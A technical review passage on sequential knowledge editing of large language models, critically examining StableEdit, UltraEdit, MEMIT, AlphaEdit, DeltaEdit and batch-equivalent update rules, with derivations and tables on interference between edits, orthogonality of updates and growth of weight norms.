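Ma and colleagues varied the size and position of the warm-up, using Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Scores rose as the warm-up grew from 2,000 to 5,000 and 20,000 edits, and the gains were larger when it came earlier in the sequence. Both results fit the idea of virtual samples, although a larger warm-up also changes the weights more.

They then replaced the warm-up data with MedCF, a set of deliberately false medical facts. The requested edits still came from ZsRE and FEVER, a collection of claims to be judged true or false. Over 18 scores on three models, the average change was 0.43 percentage points. When they used ZsRE for the warm-up and tested on FEVER and UltraEditBench, a set of questions that Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata, the average change was 0.26 points.

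This robustness is useful in practice because an operator rarely knows in advance which edits will be needed, but its implications for the theory are unclear. If the warm-up helps by accurately estimating the mean gradient, a mean computed from medical falsehoods should be a poor substitute, unless the shared direction is much the same in all these datasets. Alternatively, the accuracy of the first estimates may have little effect on scores after 20,000 edits. Comparing the datasets' mean gradients would help decide between these explanations.

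Ma and colleagues also tested a variant that separates the effect of the running statistics from that of the weight changes. It used 100 examples to initialize the statistics but applied no warm-up edits to the model. Over 27 scores, its average change from the full StableEdit was 0.52 points, and it beat UltraEdit on 22 of them. They conclude that the warm-up works mainly by preparing the statistics.

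The result shows that StableEdit can do almost as well without the extra weight changes. It is weaker evidence that the statistics cause the gain, because the variant also uses full whitening, which UltraEdit lacks. A comparison with StableEdit without any warm-up on the same datasets is missing. The similar final scores are also puzzling, because the variant warms up on only 100 examples (one ordinary batch) instead of the usual 2,000 edits (20 batches). According to the virtual-sample formula, the smaller warm-up should make the bound on the squared error at the first requested step more than four times higher.

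## The conditions under which near-orthogonality protects earlier edits

Theorem 3.8 concerns pairs of updates late in a long sequence. Whether near-orthogonality protects a particular earlier edit depends partly on conditions the theorem assumes, mainly that the value gradients stabilize as editing continues. It also depends on conditions the theorem leaves out, mainly how much the keys of different facts overlap and whether a weight matrix has room for all of them.

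### The mean gradient has to settle

Lifelong normalization removes the shared direction only if the running mean $m_t$ stays close to the true mean gradient $\mu_t$. Write $\delta_i = \mu_i - \mu_{i-1}$ for the true mean's movement at step $i$. If all batches have the same size and we ignore sampling noise, $m_t$ is the plain average of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_t$, and it lags behind by

$$\mu_t - m_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=2}^{t}(i-1)\,\delta_i .$$

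Recent movements have the largest weights because almost all the gradients in the average were computed before them. The table gives the lag when every movement points in the same direction.

| Length of the movement at step $i$ | Lag after 200 steps (20,000 edits) | Lag after 5,000 steps (500,000 edits) |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 99.5 | 2,499.5 |
| $1/\sqrt i$ | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| $1/i$ | 0.97 | 1.00 |
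| $1/i^{1.5}$ | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Only the last row satisfies the assumption of Ma and colleagues, which requires the movement to shrink faster than $1/t$. A movement of exactly $1/t$ leaves a constant lag, so the assumption could not be much weaker for movement in one direction. It is still restrictive, because movements that shrink this fast have a finite total length. The mean gradient must therefore converge to a fixed vector, however many facts the editor later changes.

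Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the size of each update, but it still allows the steady movement in the first row. The updates can't shrink towards zero to prevent this movement and still make edits, because changing the output for a key $k$ by $r$ requires an update with a Frobenius norm of at least $\|r\|/\|k\|$. The mean gradient must therefore settle for some other reason. Perhaps the updates change the weights in ways that hardly affect the average gradient, but their proofs do not establish this.

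### What the measured drift can show

Nobody can observe the true mean directly, so Ma and colleagues plotted how far the *running* mean moves from one step to the next. During 20,000 FEVER edits to three models, this distance usually fell below 0.01 within tens of steps. They found a similar pattern during 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits and took both results as consistent with their assumption. By the update rule, however, the distance is the length of

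$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \frac1t\,(\bar g_t - m_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the mean gradient of the new batch. The factor $1/t$ makes this small late in the sequence even if the true mean never settles.

Suppose the true mean alternates between $a$ and $-a$, moving by $2\|a\|$ at every step. The running mean stays near zero, so it is always wrong by about $\|a\|$. But it moves by only about $\|a\|/t$ at step $t$, or $0.005\|a\|$ at step 200, so the plotted curve would fall smoothly even though the assumption failed at every step.

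If the true mean moved steadily in one direction by a distance $D$ per step, the running mean would move by $D/2$ per step, and the plotted curve would level off instead of falling. Ma and colleagues describe their curves as dropping quickly and then staying in a low, stable range. If the curves are flat in that range, the gap between new gradients and the running mean is growing in proportion to $t$, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. But a curve that falls as $1/t$ also looks flat on a linear axis, so their description fits both cases.

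Multiplying each plotted value by $t$ would remove the ambiguity, because the product is the distance between the new batch's mean and the running mean. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.5 at step 50 and a distance of 50 at step 5,000. One could then compare these distances with the sampling noise expected from a batch of 100.

The covariance estimate has a similar problem of scale. The bound on its error includes a constant that does not vanish. At a batch size of 100, this constant is at least 41 times $\sigma_+$, the upper limit on the covariance's largest eigenvalue. Whitening divides by the square root of the covariance, so only the relative error matters, and changing the units of the gradients would not affect it. Ma and colleagues argue that the constant is small because the largest eigenvalue of the running covariance is at most about $10^{-4}$ in their experiments,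 but the covariance they want to estimate is equally small.

One measurement suggests that the gradients do not always settle. During the WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the condition number of the running covariance rose temporarily around 400,000 edits. By then a single batch had a weight of only 1 in 4,000, so many unusual gradients were probably needed to change the estimate noticeably. UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's held up much better.

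### An abrupt change of data

The theorem also assumes that all edits are independent draws from one distribution. Real edits cluster in time, for example after an election. Ma and colleagues tested a sudden change in distribution on Llama-3-8B by warming up StableEdit on ZsRE, making 20,000 edits from UltraEditBench, and then making 400 edits from ZsRE. Each cell of the table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity.

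| Editor | 20,000 UltraEditBench edits | 400 ZsRE edits |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 85.7%, 81.3%, 68.7% | 79.1%, 69.0%, 41.7% |
| StableEdit without the switch | 88.9%, 85.5%, 69.1% | 93.3%, 86.7%, 47.9% |
| StableEdit with the switch | 87.0%, 83.2%, 67.5% | 89.5%, 84.8%, 46.4% |

StableEdit tolerates some violation of its assumptions. After the usual warm-up of 2,000 edits, the 400 new edits make up less than 2% of the data used to compute the running statistics, so the editor normalized them with statistics from mostly different data. Nine in ten still succeeded. Either the two datasets have similar mean gradients, which is plausible because both consist of short factual questions, or new edits do not need a very accurate mean. The ZsRE warm-up also made the switch less abrupt, since the statistics already included 2,000 gradients from that dataset.

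The advantage over UltraEdit is harder to interpret. UltraEdit's scores on the 20,000 edits are identical to those in the ordinary experiment, so it apparently never went through the switch. Its score on 400 ZsRE edits, 79.1% compared with 90.1% on 20,000, may be lower simply because it started without accumulated statistics.

Ma and colleagues ran two tests that began with the same ZsRE warm-up and 20,000 UltraEditBench edits. The test of mismatched warm-up data stopped there, and efficacy was 88.5%. The other test added 400 ZsRE edits in four updates, and efficacy was 87.0%. If the 87.0% is for the UltraEditBench edits, scored after the switch to ZsRE, and if the difference is not chance, then four updates with a different kind of data undid about 300 of the 20,000 edits. A longer run after the switch would show whether the loss continues.

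### The first edits and the original model

The theorem's remainder vanishes only when both steps are late, so it gives no guarantee for the first edits. For unrelated edits, this gap looks repairable. Split a late update into its bias part and its specific part, and take the expected inner product of each with the first update. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\langle\Delta_t^{\text{bias}},\Delta_1\rangle_F\big| \le \sqrt{C_{\text{bias}}\,\mathrm{MSE}_t\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_1\|_F^2},$$

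which vanishes as $t$ grows, even though the first step is early. The specific part contributes nothing on average if neither the keys nor the earlier edits predict the new corrections, apart from the small influence of the current batch on the whitening matrix. Ma and colleagues apply the inequality to the specific part as well, and in doing so discard this independence. Two early updates can still overlap strongly, because both have large bias parts.

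No such repair is available for the original model's knowledge. Pretraining is not one of the updates in the sequence, so the inner product between two updates does not directly indicate whether they preserve that knowledge. The effect of an update on a pretrained fact with key $k$ depends on $\Delta_t k$, which the theorem does not address.

### A small inner product is not a right angle

The inner product of two updates can be small because they are nearly perpendicular or because they are short. Every update is proportional to the step size $\gamma$, which Ma and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For the same gradients and keys, dividing $\gamma$ by 10 makes every inner product 100 times smaller without changing any angle.

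When Ma and colleagues removed lifelong normalization, the updates to GPT-J shrank almost to nothing, while the cosines between neighbouring updates moved away from zero. Updates this small can have a tiny inner product even when they point in similar directions.

The theorem proves only an upper bound on the size of the updates, but it would also need a lower bound to infer the angle between them from their inner product. As shown above, a successful edit requires an update of size at least $\|r\|/\|k\|$, so a vanishing inner product does suggest a right angle as long as the editor keeps working. But even a right angle between updates does not protect an earlier edit if the later update uses the same key, as the counterexample with two perpendicular outputs for one key showed.

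### How far the keys of different facts overlap

Hu and colleagues measured this overlap in 2024 using 128 CounterFact facts that all the models in their study could complete. They recorded each key at the last token of the subject's name and estimated the covariance $C$ from Wikipedia text. For every pair of keys, they computed $p(k_i,k_j)$, the fraction of a ROME correction to key $k_i$ that also reaches key $k_j$. The most extreme values in the first layer (layer 0) of four models were as follows.

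| Model | Values of at least 0.90 | 20th-highest value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 0.07 |

In GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 ordered pairs have a value of 1.00, and the next-highest value is 0.13. These 14 are seven pairs of facts, each counted in both directions. In one pair, both facts have the same subject, the University of Washington. The subjects of other pairs include the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and the operating systems Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues interpret these values as a sign that the facts are closely related. They predict that an edit changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

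A simpler explanation is that the subjects in each pair probably share their last token, since they end in the same letters or digits. In GPT-J, each feed-forward layer works in parallel with the attention layer and receives the same input. In the first layer, that input depends only on the current token, so two subjects with the same last token must have identical keys. This would explain the values of exactly 1.00 and the sudden drop to 0.13. GPT-2 applies attention first, which mixes in earlier tokens, and most of its highest values are slightly below 1.

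We can therefore infer little from these extreme cases about the layers that editors usually change. For ZsRE, StableEdit edits the last four of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, where attention has had many chances to combine "Vladimir" with the surname. But later layers are not necessarily safe, since Hu and colleagues found across eight models that the distribution of $p$ had a less pronounced peak at zero there, which they interpret as more overlap between facts in general.

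Even rare overlaps matter when a network is edited many times, because each edit can overlap with any of the others. If the proportion found in GPT-J's first layer, 14 in 16,256 pairs, also held among 20,000 edits, the average edit would share its key with about 17 others. The average overlap across all pairs could still be near zero, so it would not reveal these shared keys.

Overlap is also asymmetric. In GPT-2 Small, an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 passes on 94% of its correction to Windows 8.1, while an edit to Windows 8.1 passes on 82% to Mac OS X 10.1. In the whitened space, $p$ is the cosine between the two keys multiplied by the ratio of the affected key's length to the edited key's length. At the same angle, earlier edits with longer whitened keys are therefore more exposed to interference.

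In the last layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees after whitening, but that the keys showed no tendency to be orthogonal without it. The result for whitened keys applies to ROME and MEMIT, which use the covariance of old keys. UltraEdit and StableEdit fit their updates to the raw keys, so the near-orthogonality of whitened keys can't explain a zero cosine between their updates.

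### How a mixed batch can protect earlier keys

Centring the gradients can nevertheless protect earlier keys that overlap with the new ones. Suppose that every key is the sum of a common part $c$ and an individual part, and that all the individual parts have the same length $\|z\|$ and are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another. A batch of $n$ edits requests the output changes $v_1,\dots,v_n$, with average $\bar v$. For any key $k$ outside the batch, UltraEdit's ridge regression then gives

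$$\Delta k = \frac{n\|c\|^2}{n\|c\|^2+\|z\|^2+\lambda}\;\bar v .$$

The output for the earlier key shifts by almost exactly the average of the new corrections. With raw gradients, this average points in the shared direction, so every update pushes every earlier output the same way. Centring the gradients brings the average close to zero.

For example, suppose the common and individual parts are equally long, $\lambda$ is negligible, and each requested change has length 1. In a batch of 100, the fraction in the formula is 0.99. If the centred corrections point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.1, and the earlier output shifts by about the same amount. If instead the raw corrections share a component of length 0.9, the earlier output shifts by about 0.9.

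Single edits are not averaged in this way, so the fraction is 0.5 and each edit shifts an earlier output by half the length of its own correction. A hundred such shifts in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 5, compared with 0.1 for one batch of 100. This may partly explain why RLEdit collapsed under single edits but not in batches of 100, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

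In this model, centring benefits earlier edits even though their keys are far from orthogonal to the new ones, but only when the batches are large and contain mixed facts. If all the questions in a batch push the output in a similar direction, the batch still has a large average after centring and shifts every key that contains $c$.

### Interference measured as superimposed noise

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measured interference with the keys themselves. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B on CounterFact with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and wrote each single-edit update as $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^\top$. The vector $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the update moves the output, and $\beta_i^\top k$ determines how strongly a key $k$ activates it. They define the *superimposed noise* of edit $e$ as

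$$\mathrm{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i\Delta_ik_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_ek_e\|^2 .$$

The share of successful edits fell as the average noise rose, and fell sharply beyond a certain level. MEMIT's noise on Llama-3-8B was so high that Cao and colleagues left it off their plot. The sharp drop fits the idea that an answer can survive moderate shifts in a layer's output. But both noise and failures grow with the number of edits, so the correlation alone can't establish that one causes the other.

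The definition is flawed because noise can be negative for a damaged edit. If an edit moves the output by $(2,0)$ and the other updates add $(-1,0)$, half of the correction is lost, yet the noise is $1-4=-3$. The average could therefore be near zero because positive and negative values from damaged edits cancel. The length of the shift caused by *later* updates, $\|\sum_{i>e}\Delta_ik_e\|$, would be a better measure.

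Cao and colleagues then measured wrong activations by averaging $\beta_i^\top k_e$ over pairs of different edits. On GPT-2 XL, the average was much smaller for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT, which they attribute to AlphaEdit's null-space projection and its penalty for disturbing earlier edits. AlphaEdit still lost accuracy as the sequence of edits grew. They conclude that an editor must both reduce wrong activations and keep the output directions $\alpha_i$ apart.

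The conclusion doesn't follow from this result. Let $a_i$ stand for the activation of update $i$ by the key of edit $e$. The definition then becomes

$$\mathrm{noise}_e = \sum_{i\neq e}a_i^2\,\|\alpha_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}a_i a_j\,\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j .$$

Every term contains at least one wrong activation, so if all wrong activations were zero, the noise would be zero whatever the output directions. AlphaEdit's decline means its remaining wrong activations were still too large or too numerous. The average may also understate them, because positive and negative activations cancel and a few very large ones hardly affect it.

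Their editor, DeltaEdit, nevertheless works on the output side. Before each edit, it multiplies the new key by the sum of all earlier updates. If the resulting vector is unusually long compared with those from recent edits, DeltaEdit finds the new value using only output directions that the earlier updates did not use. This is a conditional form of the projection in O-Edit+, so it may leave most edits at full strength. Cao and colleagues report that DeltaEdit has higher success rates than existing editors.

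DeltaEdit protects at most three quarters of the output directions (3,072 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B) to leave enough for new edits. Beyond that limit, it stops protecting the directions in which earlier updates have changed the weights least. An edit that needed only a small change can therefore be the first to lose protection.

### When overlap between related facts helps

In Theorem 3.8, related edits keep a nonzero overlap however late they come. Ma and colleagues call this interference, but an edit needs some overlap to carry over to paraphrases, whose keys are close to the edited key but not identical. If the two keys are equally long and have a cosine of 0.9, a simple rank-one update gives the paraphrase 90% of the correction. An editor that affected only the edited key would score well on efficacy but fail on generalization.

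Overlap between two different facts can also be harmless if the same weight change is right for both. For example, suppose a model has a single output and two unit-length keys, $k_1$ and $k_2$, at an angle $\theta$, and one weight vector $w^*$ gives the right output for both. The model starts from zero weights and learns the right output for $k_1$, then for $k_2$, each exactly and with the smallest possible weight change.

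After the first step, the remaining error $w^*-w$ is perpendicular to $k_1$. Let $a$ be the length of its component in the plane of the two keys. The output for $k_2$ is then wrong by $a\sin\theta$. Correcting it shifts the output for $k_1$ by

$$a\sin\theta\cos\theta = \tfrac{a}{2}\sin 2\theta .$$

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the keys is 90 degrees, because the keys do not overlap. It is also zero at 0 degrees, because the model has already learned the second fact from the first update. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, where the keys are similar enough to interfere but too different for the model to learn the second fact from the first update.

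The result is different if the two requested outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are unrelated. The second correction is then $y_2-y_1\cos\theta$, and it shifts the first output by $\cos\theta\,(y_2-y_1\cos\theta)$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, this shift approaches $y_2-y_1$, so in the limit the second fact completely overwrites the first.

Edits with overlapping keys can require related or unrelated changes. When a company moves its headquarters, the answers about its city and country change together, and an update for one may help the other. CounterFact assigns false answers to its subjects, so two similar subjects can require unrelated changes. The same amount of key overlap can therefore do more harm on CounterFact than in a stream of real updates. To distinguish these cases, a measure of overlap would have to include the corrections as well as the keys.

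### More edits than input directions

The edited matrix in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B has 14,336 input dimensions, so at most 14,336 edits can each have their own orthogonal input direction. A sequence of 20,000 edits exceeds that limit, and a sequence of two million would need about 140 times as many dimensions. Two million updates could still be orthogonal to one another in the Frobenius sense, because the space of whole matrices has about 59 million dimensions. Treating four edited layers as one wide layer raises the number of input dimensions only to 57,344, and fewer of these are usable because real keys vary unevenly across them.

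Strict protection requires much larger updates well before the limit. If only a share $f$ of a new key's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to every earlier key, an update restricted to those directions must be $1/\sqrt f$ times as long as an unrestricted one to make the same correction. At $f = 0.01$ it is ten times as long, and it disturbs any unrecorded knowledge in those directions correspondingly more.

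If the keys share directions instead, there is a minimum amount of overlap. Arrange the cosines between $N$ keys in an $N\times N$ matrix. With $d$ inputs, this matrix has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to $N$. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared cosines, is smallest when they are equal, so it is at least $N^2/d$. After we subtract the $N$ entries that compare a key with itself, the squared cosines between an average key and all the others add up to at least

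$$\frac{N}{d}-1 .$$

Suppose each update uses its edit's key as the input direction and changes the output for that key by a vector of length 1, in a direction unrelated to those of the other updates. On average, half of the other edits come after a given edit, so the squared interference with an average edit is at least half of the quantity above.

| Number of edits | Sum of squared cosines per key, at least | Typical interference, relative to one correction |
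|---|---|---|
| 14,336 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 33.9 | 4.1 |
| 2,000,000 | 138.5 | 8.3 |

These are the lowest possible values, which assume that keys are spread as evenly as the space allows. The interference comes from the number of key pairs, even though each pair may overlap very little. With two million evenly spread keys, the typical cosine is only 0.008.

A model might tolerate the minimum interference at 20,000 edits. At two million, the interference would be eight times as large as the correction it disturbs, yet the scores of UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit stayed fairly stable up to that number. Separate input directions can't explain this stability. More likely, the corrections in a mixed batch largely cancel for keys outside the batch, or many of the edits are similar enough to support one another.

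## Why orthogonal updates still add up

Even if no update disturbs an earlier edit, the weights keep moving away from their pretrained values. Let $D_n = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n$ be the total weight change after $n$ updates. Its squared norm is the sum of all the pairwise inner products, including each update's product with itself:

$$\|D_n\|_F^2 = \sum_i\|\Delta_i\|_F^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle_F .$$

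If every update has norm 1 and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the right-hand side is $n + n(n-1)c$. The total weight change then has the following norm.

| Number of updates | All orthogonal | Cosine 0.0001 | Cosine 0.01 | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 14.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 141 | 1,005 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,050 | 100,005 | 1,000,000 |

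Orthogonality reduces the growth of the total from $n$ to $\sqrt n$, but the total still has no limit. Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the size of each update. Even if the updates don't overlap, this bound guarantees only that the total grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

A cosine of 0.01 means that 1% of each update's squared length lies along a direction that all the updates share. These shared parts have length 0.1 each and add up to 1,000 after 10,000 updates, while the remaining parts add up to 99.5. The average cosine affects the total more than the spread does. If the cosines scattered around zero with a typical size of 0.01, they would mostly cancel, and the total would stay within about 1% of 100.

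### Solving all the edits again at every step

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues compare three ways of computing a sequence of updates. *History-agnostic* editors such as MEMIT ignore earlier edits. *History-regularized* editors such as AlphaEdit penalize changes to the outputs for earlier keys. After each edit, their own *batch-equivalent* rule produces exactly the same weights as a single MEMIT update on all the edits so far.

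To derive the rule, let $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ be the change that edit $i$ requests relative to the original weights, and define

$$A_t = \lambda K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^\top, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i\le t}r_ik_i^\top .$$

The matrix $A_t$ accumulates the overlaps of all the keys, and the batch solution is $D_t = B_tA_t^{-1}$. Since $B_{t-1} = D_{t-1}A_{t-1}$ and $A_{t-1} = A_t - k_tk_t^\top$,

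$$B_t = D_{t-1}A_{t-1} + r_tk_t^\top = D_{t-1}A_t + (r_t - D_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

Multiplying by $A_t^{-1}$ gives the update

$$\Delta_t = (r_t - D_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1} = (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}.$$

The bracket on the right is the error, the difference between the requested value and the edited layer's current output. The inverse of $A_t$ determines which input directions the correction applies to.

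The update is smaller along directions that earlier keys have used. In the earlier example with nine common keys and one rare one, MEMIT's update for the key $(1,1)$ had the first row $(0.11,\,0.95)$ and made about half of the requested change. If eight earlier edits had used the rare key $(0,1)$, changes along its direction would be penalized more heavily. The row would then be $(0.18,\,0.18)$ and would make only 18% of the requested change.

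When two edits need the same direction, the rule revises the earlier solution. Suppose a key originally returns $(0,0)$, one edit has the target $(2,0)$, and a later edit has the target $(0,2)$ for the same key. If the pretraining term is negligible, the rule first changes the output to $(2,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$, the least-squares compromise. The second update partly undoes the first, so their inner product is negative (cosine −0.71), and the total weight change is smaller than it would be if two updates of these sizes were orthogonal. For a key of length 1, its norm is 1.41 instead of 2.45.

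A compromise is wrong if the second request is meant to replace the first, as when a new person takes office. The editor would then have to remove the obsolete pair from $A_t$ and $B_t$.

### Where history-regularized editing differs

Liu and colleagues write both rules as a single formula with a parameter $\beta$:

$$\Delta_t = (r_t - \beta D_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the batch-equivalent rule, and $\beta = 0$ gives history-regularized editing. Both use the same $A_t$, so both make smaller changes along directions that earlier edits used. They differ only in that history-regularized editing omits the term $D_{t-1}k_t$, the change that earlier updates have already made to the output for the new key. It therefore adds the full request to that change. In the example with two requests for one key, the history-regularized rule adds $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$. This second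 update is orthogonal to the first, and the total has norm 2.24 instead of 1.41.

The contrast depends on how an editor measures $r_t$. In the formulas for MEMIT and AlphaEdit given earlier, $R$ is already the shortfall from the *current* weights. The batch-equivalent rule uses the same shortfall, $v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$, so history-regularized editing would be identical to it if both used the same requested value. The remaining difference is where the requested value comes from. The usual editors search for it by adding a correction to the edited model's current output. The batch-equivalent rule takes keys and requested values from the original weights, so drift in the edited model can't change them.

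This guarantee covers a single edited layer, or several layers with independent objectives. In ordinary multi-layer MEMIT, an update to one layer changes the keys that reach the next. Liu and colleagues tested this case with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. Recomputing the requested values on the edited model, instead of taking them from the original, raised efficacy from 89.7% to 93.8% on CounterFact and from 88.8% to 98.3% on ZsRE. Edits can therefore apparently last without fixed requested values, although exact equivalence still requires them.

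Rounding errors also matter. After 10,000 edits to the same model, a version that updated both the inverse of $A_t$ and the weights step by step reached 81.2% on CounterFact, while a true batch update reached 91.3%. Recomputing the inverse each time raised the step-by-step score to 88.2%. A third version matched the batch result by storing $A_t$ and $B_t$ and computing the total change afresh from the original weights, so errors could not accumulate from one weight update to the next.

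### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the norm of the edited weights for each rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{history-agnostic:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t,\\
\text{history-regularized:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t),\\
\text{batch-equivalent:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}.
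\end{aligned}$$

They assume that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no correction $r_t$ longer than $C_r$. They also assume that keys vary in every input direction, so that all eigenvalues of the expected $kk^\top$ are at least $\alpha > 0$. The constant $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the pretraining term.

The rates come from the size of $A_t^{-1}$. If an editor leaves the earlier keys out of the matrix it inverts, that matrix does not grow with $t$, and every update can be equally long. Including them makes $A_t$ grow in proportion to $t$, so the length of update $t$ is at most a constant times $1/t$, and the sum of these lengths grows at most logarithmically. The batch solution divides a sum of $t$ corrections by a matrix that also grows in proportion to $t$, so its size stays bounded.

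Liu and colleagues use a layer with one input and one output to show that the bounds can't be improved in general. Every edit has the key 1 and the correction $r_t = 1$. The left column of results below gives the total weight change after 10,000 edits. The right column gives the change when the calculation includes a pretraining term of 15,000, the default weight in MEMIT.

| Rule | Pretraining term 1 | Pretraining term 15,000 |
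|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| History-regularized | 8.8 | 0.51 |
| Batch-equivalent | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The large differences in the left column appear only where edits outweigh the pretraining term, which may happen in directions that Wikipedia text rarely uses. In a direction that edits and Wikipedia text use equally, the three rules barely differ over 10,000 edits. The growth rates alone therefore don't explain why history-agnostic editors fail within a few hundred edits.

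The proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds also assume a condition that a sequence of this length cannot meet. They require the keys of the edits to cover every input direction, with no eigenvalue of $\frac1t\sum_{i\le t}k_ik_i^\top$ below $\alpha$. But $t$ keys span at most $t$ directions, and the edited matrices of Llama-3-8B have 14,336 inputs. After 10,000 single edits, at least 4,336 eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and the condition cannot hold until there have been at least 14,336 edits.

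Without this condition, the pretraining term still limits $A_t^{-1}$, and the same kind of argument gives

$$\|D_t\|_F \le \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\sqrt t$$

for the batch-equivalent rule. This is the growth rate of orthogonal updates, and orthogonal keys attain it. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles, and the pretraining term is the identity matrix, then $D_{t-1}k_t = 0$ at every step. All three rules then make the same update, and the total grows like $\sqrt t$. They differ only when keys overlap, so the batch-equivalent rule has no advantage over the others on perfectly separated edits.

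### The measured weights keep growing slowly

Liu and colleagues applied the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT to five layers of Qwen3-8B, with one CounterFact edit per update, and recorded the norm of each edited matrix.

| Edits | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 177 | 181 | 182 | 191 |
| 2,000 | 177 | 178 | 182 | 183 | 194 |
| 4,000 | 188 | 182 | 184 | 186 | 199 |
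| 8,000 | 206 | 187 | 187 | 190 | 209 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 189 | 189 | 192 | 214 |

The middle layers change little, but layer 4 grows by a quarter. It gains 7, then 11, then 18 with each doubling of the number of edits, whereas logarithmic growth would add the same amount each time. Layer 4 therefore grows faster than a logarithm over this range. This is compatible with the theorem's constant bound for this rule, since the weights may still be far below it, but the measurements don't show a plateau. On ZsRE, layer 4 rose similarly, from 168 to 208.

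The growth is nevertheless slowing. The squared norm of layer 4 rose by about 2,400 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, but by only about 1,300 between 9,000 and 10,000. If the updates had all been the same size and orthogonal to each other and to the original weights, the squared norm would have risen by the same amount in both intervals.

The norm of the weights can also understate how far they have moved. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the weights of layer 4 must have moved by at least 42, the difference between the two norms. If they moved at right angles to the weights at 1,000 edits, the distance was about 127. Liu and colleagues also tracked the total change in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and it was smallest with the batch-equivalent rule.

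### Accounting for earlier edits usually shortens the total

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues give a theorem comparing the first two rules. If no two updates have a negative inner product, a penalty for disturbing earlier edits makes the total weight change after two or more edits strictly smaller. In outline, the penalty steers each update away from the input directions of earlier edits, which reduces the pairwise inner products and hence their sum.

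The stated assumption is not quite sufficient, so the theorem must need a further condition that excludes cases like the following. In the example with nine common keys and one rare one, if we edit the key $(1,1)$ and then the common key $(1,0)$, with corrections of length 1 in perpendicular output directions, all inner products between updates are zero. The penalty changes the second update's input direction from $(0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.095,\,-0.048)$, which is 6% longer, so the total is longer too. The new second component partly offsets the first on the earlier key, which halves the interference with that key but lengthens the update.

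The assumption also excludes the negative inner products that help the batch-equivalent rule. Liu and colleagues made the assumption to rule out contradictory edits that cancel each other, such as one that makes Paris the capital of France and another that makes London the capital.

Their measurements are better evidence than the theorem. During 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the total weight change stayed much smaller when they included the keys of earlier edits. They also tried doubling MEMIT's pretraining term from 15,000 to 30,000 and, separately, replacing the earlier keys with keys from randomly chosen edits. Both reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful. The random keys add a similar amount of regularization in the wrong directions, so the benefit evidently depends on knowing which directions the editor has already used.

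### Trimming updates afterwards

Several methods keep the update rule but trim the resulting matrix before adding it to the weights. RECT sets its small entries to zero, AdaEdit discards components with small singular values, and PRUNE limits how unevenly the accumulated change stretches its inputs. SPHERE removes the part of the update that lies in the main directions of the existing weights. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), which introduced SPHERE, reports that editing failures coincide with large fluctuations in how evenly a layer's neurons spread over a sphere.

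Trimming shortens the updates but doesn't necessarily change how they add up. If 10,000 updates of length 1 all point in the same direction, halving each one reduces the length of their sum from 10,000 to 5,000. If the updates were orthogonal, their sum would have a length of 100 without any trimming. Trimming the aligned updates enough to match that would shrink each one to 1% of its length, which would leave little of the edits.

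Liu and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that trimmed updates obey the same bound as the underlying editor, as long as trimming never lengthens an update. The bound is tight only because the trimming strength may be zero, which leaves the updates unchanged, so the result doesn't prove that trimming is useless.

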